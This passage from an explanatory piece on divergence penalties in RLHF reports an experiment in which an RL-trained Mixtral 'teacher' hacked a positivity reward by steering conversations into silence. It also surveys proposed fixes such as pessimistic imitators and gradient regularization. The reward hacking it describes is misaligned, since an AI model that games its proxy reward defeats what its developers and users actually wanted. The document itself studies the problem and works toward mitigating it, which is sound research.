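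One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student. A second copy, trained by reinforcement learning, played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. The teacher had a strict KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. In all three runs with a 20-nat budget, and in the three runs kept out of four with a 10-nat budget, the teacher used much of its budget early in the conversation to switch to silence. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once both sides are silent, staying silent adds little divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared conversations, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time.

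Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) looks like those the 10-nat policy produces, so they infer that the policy is more than 10 nats from real teachers. That inference rests on their judgement about the data. The experiment also differs from the theorem's setting, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian predictor and the simplicity of silence did not come from its maximising reward. It does show that a policy can redirect an imitator towards a simple pattern with only a small KL divergence. They tested no other divergence.

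Their proposed remedy is to make the default a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the person gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask a human for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so every policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the person. So far this is only theory, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model.

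### Correcting the reward instead

Some recent results suggest that developers can do without a divergence penalty if they handle the reward's errors another way. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that KL helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary once further training had made the reward model cautious about unfamiliar responses. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on large training gradients, which did better than KL in most comparisons. Keeping the KL penalty but periodically resetting the default to the current policy did slightly better when the reward model was most accurate and hacking was rarer.

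The quality of the default policy and the proxy reward also limits what any divergence can achieve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes this point about all the divergences that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. If neither the default nor the proxy is good enough, a strong penalty keeps the policy near a mediocre default, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.
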